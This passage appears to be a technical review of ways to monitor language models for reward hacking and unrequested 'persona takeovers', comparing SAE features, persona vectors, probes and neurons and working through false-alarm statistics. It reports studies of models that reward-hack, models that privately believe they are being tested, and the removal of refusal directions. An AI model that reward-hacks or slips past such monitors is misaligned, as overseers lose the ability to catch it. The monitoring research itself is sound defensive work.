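They fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Falcon models on ordinary instructions or on examples of reward hacking, and trained SAEs on both versions' activations. A simple classifier then used the SAE features to estimate, at each token, the probability $p_{t,\ell}$ that the activation at layer $\ell$ came from the hacking version. The score for a whole response is an average over its tokens $T$ and the monitored layers $L$:

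$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,\ell}$$

The monitor flags a response if the response's score exceeds 0.5. It was tested on models trained with 5% to 100% reward-hacking data, with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers as the reference. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall (the share of true cases caught), ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

F1 can overstate how well a detector works when positive cases are common. If 90% of a model's answers were reward hacks, flagging every answer would give a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95. The same rule would be useless if hacks were rare.

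The average scores changed differently in each model over the course of its written reasoning. In Llama they started high and declined, while in Qwen they rose towards the end. In Falcon the timing depended on how much reward-hacking data the model had been trained on. Harmful signals therefore don't always build up as the reasoning goes on.

However, the curves can't show where hacking began. During training, each token was labeled according to the model version that wrote it, so an ordinary "the" from the hacking version counted as a positive example. A high score at a token means the activation looks typical of the hacking version. So Wilhelm and colleagues don't treat the token scores as true labels and make one decision per response.

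### Why rare takeovers produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 90% of takeovers and wrongly flags 1% of other responses, and a takeover occurs once in 10,000 responses. In a million responses there are 100 takeovers, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 responses, which is 9,999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

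The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 responses, for half the alarms to be correct. Even at 0.04%, the upper limit for Llama's ISM feature, there would be more than four false alarms per real takeover.

An alarm can be useful even if only 0.9% of the responses it flags are takeovers. It narrows a million responses to about 10,100, and takeovers are 90 times more common among those than in the full set. A slower, more careful reader, such as a large language model instructed to check for an unrequested character, could then examine the flagged responses. Automatically stopping all of them would be much harder to justify.

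The detector's alarms would also be correct more often where takeovers are more common. If takeovers occurred in 1% of responses, 48% of the alarms would be correct. A persona feature could therefore be more useful to a company in long emotional conversations than in requests for spreadsheet formulas, provided the false-alarm rate stayed the same. The stress samples from Gemma suggest that the rate might differ between the two.

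### From tokens to responses

A token-level monitor gets a new chance to make a mistake at every step. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 500-token response is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{500} \approx 4.9\%$$

if errors at different tokens are independent. Keeping the response-level rate at 1% would require a token-level rate of about 0.002%.

Assuming that false firings are independent is pessimistic. If they come in runs of ten tokens, the same 0.01% of tokens forms a tenth as many separate events, and only about 0.5% of responses would contain one. Researchers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on whole responses instead of calculating it from the per-token rate.

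A monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting until the feature has fired at several tokens in a row. The table shows the average number of tokens from the start of a takeover to the alarm for two features, one that fires at 90% of a character's tokens and one that fires at 40%. The assumptions are that each feature fires by mistake at 1% of tokens in ordinary text and that all firings are independent.

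| Consecutive tokens required | False alarms per 500-token response | Tokens to alarm, 90% feature | Tokens to alarm, 40% feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 0.05% | 3.7 | 24 |

Requiring the feature to fire on more tokens in a row before flagging a takeover cuts false alarms sharply with each added token, but the delay grows quickly for a feature that fires only intermittently. In practice, false firings also cluster. If the assistant quotes a threatening letter for 40 tokens, a villain feature may stay active throughout, in which case requiring three tokens in a row will not help.

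The monitor's rule for raising an alarm has to suit the feature's firing pattern. Gemma's №133 fires over continuous stretches of a character's speech, so it would usually raise an alarm. №4360 fires mainly at the newline before the reply and would never raise one. A feature that peaks at full stops would also fail to raise one, unless the rule required activity in several consecutive sentences.

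A running average is less sensitive to gaps. If each new token has a weight of 0.1 and the feature jumps from 0 to 6 and stays there, the average passes a threshold of 3 at the seventh token. A single false spike of 6 raises it only to 0.6, but a spike of 40 would raise it to 4 and set off the alarm, so a monitor might also need to cap individual readings. These delays matter mainly for stopping a response while the model writes it, because someone reviewing a finished response can use all the evidence.

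### A fair test

For a fair test, at least two raters should first mark where another character begins speaking in each response, to the exact token. They should do this without seeing the activations, using a rule set in advance for borderline cases such as a self-proclaimed "harmful assistant". These labels make it possible to measure delay as well as recall. The token where feature #10 peaks cannot replace them because, according to Wang and colleagues, the peak often misses the tokens most indicative of misalignment.

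The negative cases should include everything that could activate a persona feature without a takeover:

| Response | Correct result | What an error would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant becomes a villain unprompted | Alarm | The feature misses obvious takeovers |
| A polite but dishonest character replaces the assistant | Alarm | The feature needs a theatrical or toxic tone |
| The user requests a villain's monologue and gets one | No alarm | The monitor ignores what the user asked for |
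| The assistant quotes abuse while helping a victim | No alarm | The feature responds to abusive words |
| The assistant refuses a persona jailbreak | No alarm | The feature responds to the prompt |
| The assistant comforts a distressed user | No alarm | The feature responds to emotional intensity |

Requested fiction will be especially hard to distinguish from a takeover. OpenAI reports that one of the passages that most activate feature #10 is fan fiction in which a character plots to trap Harry Potter into marriage. *The Assistant Axis* reports that Gemma drifted away from its assistant character in some writing tasks, probably because users had asked for particular voices. The feature may be equally active in requested and unrequested monologues, so the monitor also needs the prompt to tell them apart.

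Difficult negatives can also improve a detector. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a persona-drift detector that reads only text and compares each prompt with a set of reference examples. Adding ten examples that had caused false alarms raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 on a small balanced test set. Such examples must come from outside the test set, or the score will mostly reflect memorisation.

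Researchers should choose the features, layer and threshold on one group of models and test them on others with different fine-tuning. With a common type of classifier, Nghiem and colleagues' detector missed every dangerous checkpoint when they moved it from smaller models to Qwen 14B. After they refitted it on data from Qwen 14B, it missed 16.4%. A detector calibrated on a clean starting model also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and refitting did not fully solve the problem.

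The test also needs a baseline that uses only the text. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 activation-based detectors of harmful prompts in 15 models, setting each threshold so that the detector flagged as many benign prompts as the model refused. At the end of the user's instruction, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harm better than Latent Guard, a published activation detector, in every model.

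Detectors using activations from just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's refusals. But this gain tracked the model's own decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that the automatic labels had missed. These detectors were not persona features, and they classified prompts instead of responses. Still, a takeover monitor could easily have the same problem, appearing to detect the model's character while actually detecting villainous vocabulary.

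The text baseline is especially hard to beat for takeovers. A takeover has to be visible in the response, so a careful reader of the prompt and the finished response should find nearly all of them. A persona feature can still be useful if it takes less compute or detects takeovers earlier. To test whether it detects them earlier, both detectors should score the response after each token, using only the text written so far, with thresholds that produce the same number of false alarms per response. The same data can be used to compare the feature with linear probes, which read activations without an SAE.

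Measuring rare errors requires a large sample. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 takeover-free responses without a single alarm. Recall can be estimated from fewer cases. If the feature flags 90 of 100 takeovers, its true recall is likely between roughly 83% and 94%. But if one response in 10,000 contains a takeover, finding 100 would take about a million responses. It would be more practical to estimate recall on prompts that often lead to takeovers and the false-alarm rate on a sample of ordinary use, then combine the two with the actual takeover rate.

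## When to use a sparse autoencoder and when a simpler measure will do

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute. Even Arditi and Chen's fairly small ones were trained on 500 million tokens each. To track a known character, a researcher can instead compute a single direction from a few hundred responses, which often works as well or better. An SAE is most useful for finding characters that nobody thought to look for, provided the researcher doesn't take its features too literally.

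### How a dictionary can mislead

Suppose a model represents villainous speech with the direction (1, 0, 0), a threat with (0, 1, 0) and a boast with (0, 0, 1). It would represent a threatening villain as (1, 1, 0) and a boasting villain as (1, 0, 1). One SAE might learn the three original directions. Another might learn (1, 1, 0) as a "threatening villain" feature and (1, 0, 1) as a "boasting villain" feature. If each SAE can use two features per token, both reconstruct these two vectors perfectly.

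Only the first SAE has a feature that is active whenever the villain speaks. A researcher tracking the "threatening villain" feature in the second would see it switch off when the villain started boasting, and might conclude that the character had gone. The second SAE shows feature splitting. A penalty on the number of active features would encourage this, because the second SAE uses one active feature per token while the first uses two.

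The example also shows why two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. *Methodological disaster zone* calls this the problem of uniqueness, since more than one dictionary can reconstruct the activations with zero error. To check how much this affects the persona features, one can train a second SAE from a different random initialization and find the decoder direction closest to each feature. A feature without a close match may still be a good detector, but it is weak evidence about how the model represents the character.

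Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds but kept the SAE fixed. The features that recurred show that bad medical advice changes the model in much the same way each time. The comparison didn't test whether a newly trained SAE would contain those features, and it might not.

Some information also never reaches the features. An SAE without pressure towards sparsity could simply copy its input, which would explain nothing, so every useful SAE loses something. The standard measure of this loss is an average over all text and may hide a large loss for one character. If $\hat{v}$ is a direction for that character, scaled to length 1, a researcher can split its reading into two parts:

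$$x_t\cdot\hat v = \hat x_t\cdot\hat v + (x_t-\hat x_t)\cdot\hat v$$

If the full reading is 4 and the reconstruction accounts for 2.5, more than a third of the signal lies in the error.

A convincing label is also weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would show how many persona-like features turn up by accident.

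### Feature drift after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on GPT-4o's base model and applied it to chat and fine-tuned versions. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of transfer in six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Moving from web text to conversations raised the share of variance that the SAE failed to explain by about 5%, while moving from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better, despite training on a quarter as much data. The Qwen SAEs got only slightly worse when transferred, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training.

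Even when reconstruction is good, the base and chat models can have different features active. When the two models read identical text, their vectors differed substantially (a cosine below 0.9) at 13% to 17% of tokens. At those tokens, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this change feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly keeps the old features but changes when they are active.

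They then looked at refusal in Gemma-2-2B. In both the base and chat models, they selected the 64 features whose activation rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. The two lists had only five features in common. They combined each list's decoder directions into one direction and removed it from the chat model. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

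Anyone using a base-model SAE should therefore select features, and read their top-activating texts, in the model they intend to monitor. Instruction tuning changes a model much more than a short fine-tuning run on bad advice does, so features probably drift less between a chat model and its misaligned copy, but Galichin and colleagues did not measure that case.

### Persona vectors

Those 64 refusal features were meant to approximate a direction that was just the difference between two averages. Their best combination had a cosine of 0.51 with that direction, so it captured about a quarter of the direction's squared length. It is therefore unclear why anyone who already has examples of a behaviour should use features.

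Chen and colleagues applied the same subtraction to character traits in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, they compared a model's activations when a prompt told it to show a trait with those when a prompt told it to suppress the trait. The resulting vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the formula for a trait at layer $\ell$ as

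$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{r\in D^+} h_\ell(r)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{r\in D^-} h_\ell(r)$$

where $D^+$ is a set of responses that show the trait, $D^-$ a set that do not, and $h_\ell(r)$ the residual stream averaged over the tokens of response $r$. Both sets answer the same questions, so most of what depends on the topic cancels. Although the formula averages over tokens, a researcher can still project every token of a new response onto $v_\ell$ and get a trajectory.

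*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) shows how little data this takes. For each of eight traits, Claude wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 questions, and Llama-3.2-3B used them to generate 400 responses. A grading model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers dropped responses that scored on the wrong side of 50 for their system prompt.

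One way to predict a chatbot's personality before it writes anything is to project the activation at the last token of the system prompt onto each trait's vector. In a test of these scores, Claude wrote 25 prompts per trait, requesting the trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

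These figures show that the vectors can measure the strength of an instruction. Karny and colleagues compared the scores with the level requested, not with what the model then wrote, so the figures don't show how well the scores predict the response. The researchers also chose the best layer using the same prompts, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it would on new prompts. Shorter prompts gave larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so prompt length needs its own control, as it does for an SAE feature's maximum.

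Persona vectors vary with the examples behind them. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) computed directions for 388 traits from pairs of well-known characters, one whom people rated high in the trait and one whom they rated low. Directions for the same trait from different pairs had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions from different traits. The signal is clearly real, but one pair gives a rough version of it. Averaging helps a good deal. If the pairs are interchangeable, two directions that each average five pairs should correlate at

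$$\frac{5\times 0.595}{1+4\times 0.595}\approx 0.88.$$

How well persona vectors work also depends on the quality of the contrasting prompts used to build them. *PERSONA* (2026) steered Llama-3-8B with persona vectors and scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those prompts, and 8.93 when a model with about a billion parameters wrote them. Asking for the trait in a prompt scored 8.39, so the small model's prompts still gave an improvement, but less than half as large.

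The most serious weakness for studying villains is that the model has to generate the examples itself. Zeng and colleagues tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When the system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples, which left $D^+$ empty. They instead took the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and applied it to the original. An SAE avoids this problem because it can learn a villain feature from text the model only reads, as the toxic persona feature's top web examples suggest.

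### SAE features against probes and simple directions

A linear probe is another alternative that takes little compute. It also projects activations onto a single direction, but it learns the direction that best separates positive from negative labelled examples.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison, tests SAEs against prompting, fine-tuning, probes and other simple methods for steering and detecting concepts. It was the first direct comparison, and even simple baselines outperformed the SAEs. In Nghiem and colleagues' tests on fine-tuning checkpoints, a small SAE also did worse than a handful of trait directions.

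Other results favour SAEs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes worked better on SAE activations than on raw ones when they used each feature's maximum over the text. This agreed with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues. Part of the gain may come from taking the maximum, which suits a sparse feature because it may be active at only one revealing token. The probes also combined many features and learned from labels. The result therefore supports using SAE activations as input to a classifier, but it is weaker evidence for monitoring a single persona feature.

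*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) built personality vectors for steering from SAE features and found almost no loss in the model's general performance. With contrastive activation addition, the method that persona vectors extend, steering for conscientiousness or extraversion left about 20% of the test questions unanswerable. That method uses a difference of averages, which includes everything that differed between the two sets of responses, even length and format. With an SAE, a researcher can leave out irrelevant features. The irrelevant differences could explain the damage, but so could stronger steering, so the comparison is most informative when both methods change the trait by the same amount.

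Wang and colleagues value their SAE for a different reason: it helped them find the relevant directions faster. Benchmarks such as AxBench cannot test this because they start from a given concept, and finding the concept was the hard part in GPT-4o. A researcher who began with persona vectors would surely have computed one for "evil", but it is much less clear that they would have tried "understatement" or "scathing review", even though both features could produce misalignment.

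A long enough list of traits would narrow this gap. *The Assistant Axis* applied the same method to 240 traits, including "acerbic" and "dramatic", and a researcher could check which of those vectors moved most after fine-tuning. But someone still has to write the list, and a character that combines traits in an unexpected way might not stand out on any of them.

### Individual neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a block with thousands of hidden units called neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A decoder direction contributes to an SAE's reconstruction in much the same way, except that the neuron is part of the model. Early researchers found neurons that responded to unrelated things, most famously one in an image model that responded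 to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons, and that these concepts would have to be separated before anyone could interpret the network.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one job.

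Two further studies in November support a more careful version of the claim:

- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One Llama neuron is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel, which looks arbitrary until one sees that it promotes the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
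- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model's expert blocks, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. From a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. They still found some neurons with several unrelated meanings.

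Random text is an easy comparison. For a persona, the description would have to separate a villain from an assistant discussing villains.

If neurons are this readable, there is less reason to train a dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as SAE features. Neurons need no training, have no reconstruction error, and do not vary with a random seed. They also make model diffing simpler, because a fine-tuned model has the same neurons as the original model.

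However, even when a neuron has only one job, many other neurons may share that job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a character is presumably spread at least as widely. There are also many neurons to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons in 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% with size, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons in each layer, whereas GPT-4o's SAE described the whole residual stream at its layer with 64 features.

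Neurons also show only what the MLPs add to the residual stream. Attention, which brings in the information about who has been speaking, writes to it too. An SAE or a persona vector reads the sum of both, which is a good reason to prefer them for following a character through a response.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. No published work appears to have compared neurons with SAE persona features on the same responses.

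### Choosing by purpose

An SAE remains the best-tested way to find unknown characters, since it produced the toxic and sarcastic persona features without a list of traits. If no SAE exists for the model, comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning is an easier first step.

For a known character, a persona vector is usually better to track than SAE features. It combines the parts of a character that an SAE may have split up, and recomputing it for a new version of the model takes little work. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour informative at different stages of pretraining and after later training, so the approach is not limited to one finished model. A few SAE features are still worth recording beside the vector. If they become strongly active while the projection onto the vector stays flat, the vector is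 probably missing part of the character.

A single number gives too little detail to explain a single response. SAE features can show that the speaker is sarcastic, is discussing money and is about to quote someone, and attribution can indicate which of these affected the response. Reading the features at every token is slow. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an early version of an SAE trained on averages over whole turns, which leaves far fewer features to read but loses the order in which they occurred.

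*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from it. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so a striking explanation needs checking by another method.

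When a monitor has to use little compute, it should normally be a probe or a persona vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, either takes 4,096 multiplications per token. A JumpReLU SAE can match this for a single feature, because the monitor only has to compute that feature's row of the encoder. A TopK SAE with 131,072 features has to compute all of them to find the largest, which takes 537 million multiplications, or about 7% of what the model itself needs for the token. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking efficiently enough to run in real time, and the method is not specific to that behaviour.

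A probe for persona takeover is hard to train because labelled examples are rare. A persona vector needs only prompts that ask for the character, but its score may then reflect the request as well as the character speaking. Anyone relying on it should first test it on responses in which the character appeared without being requested.
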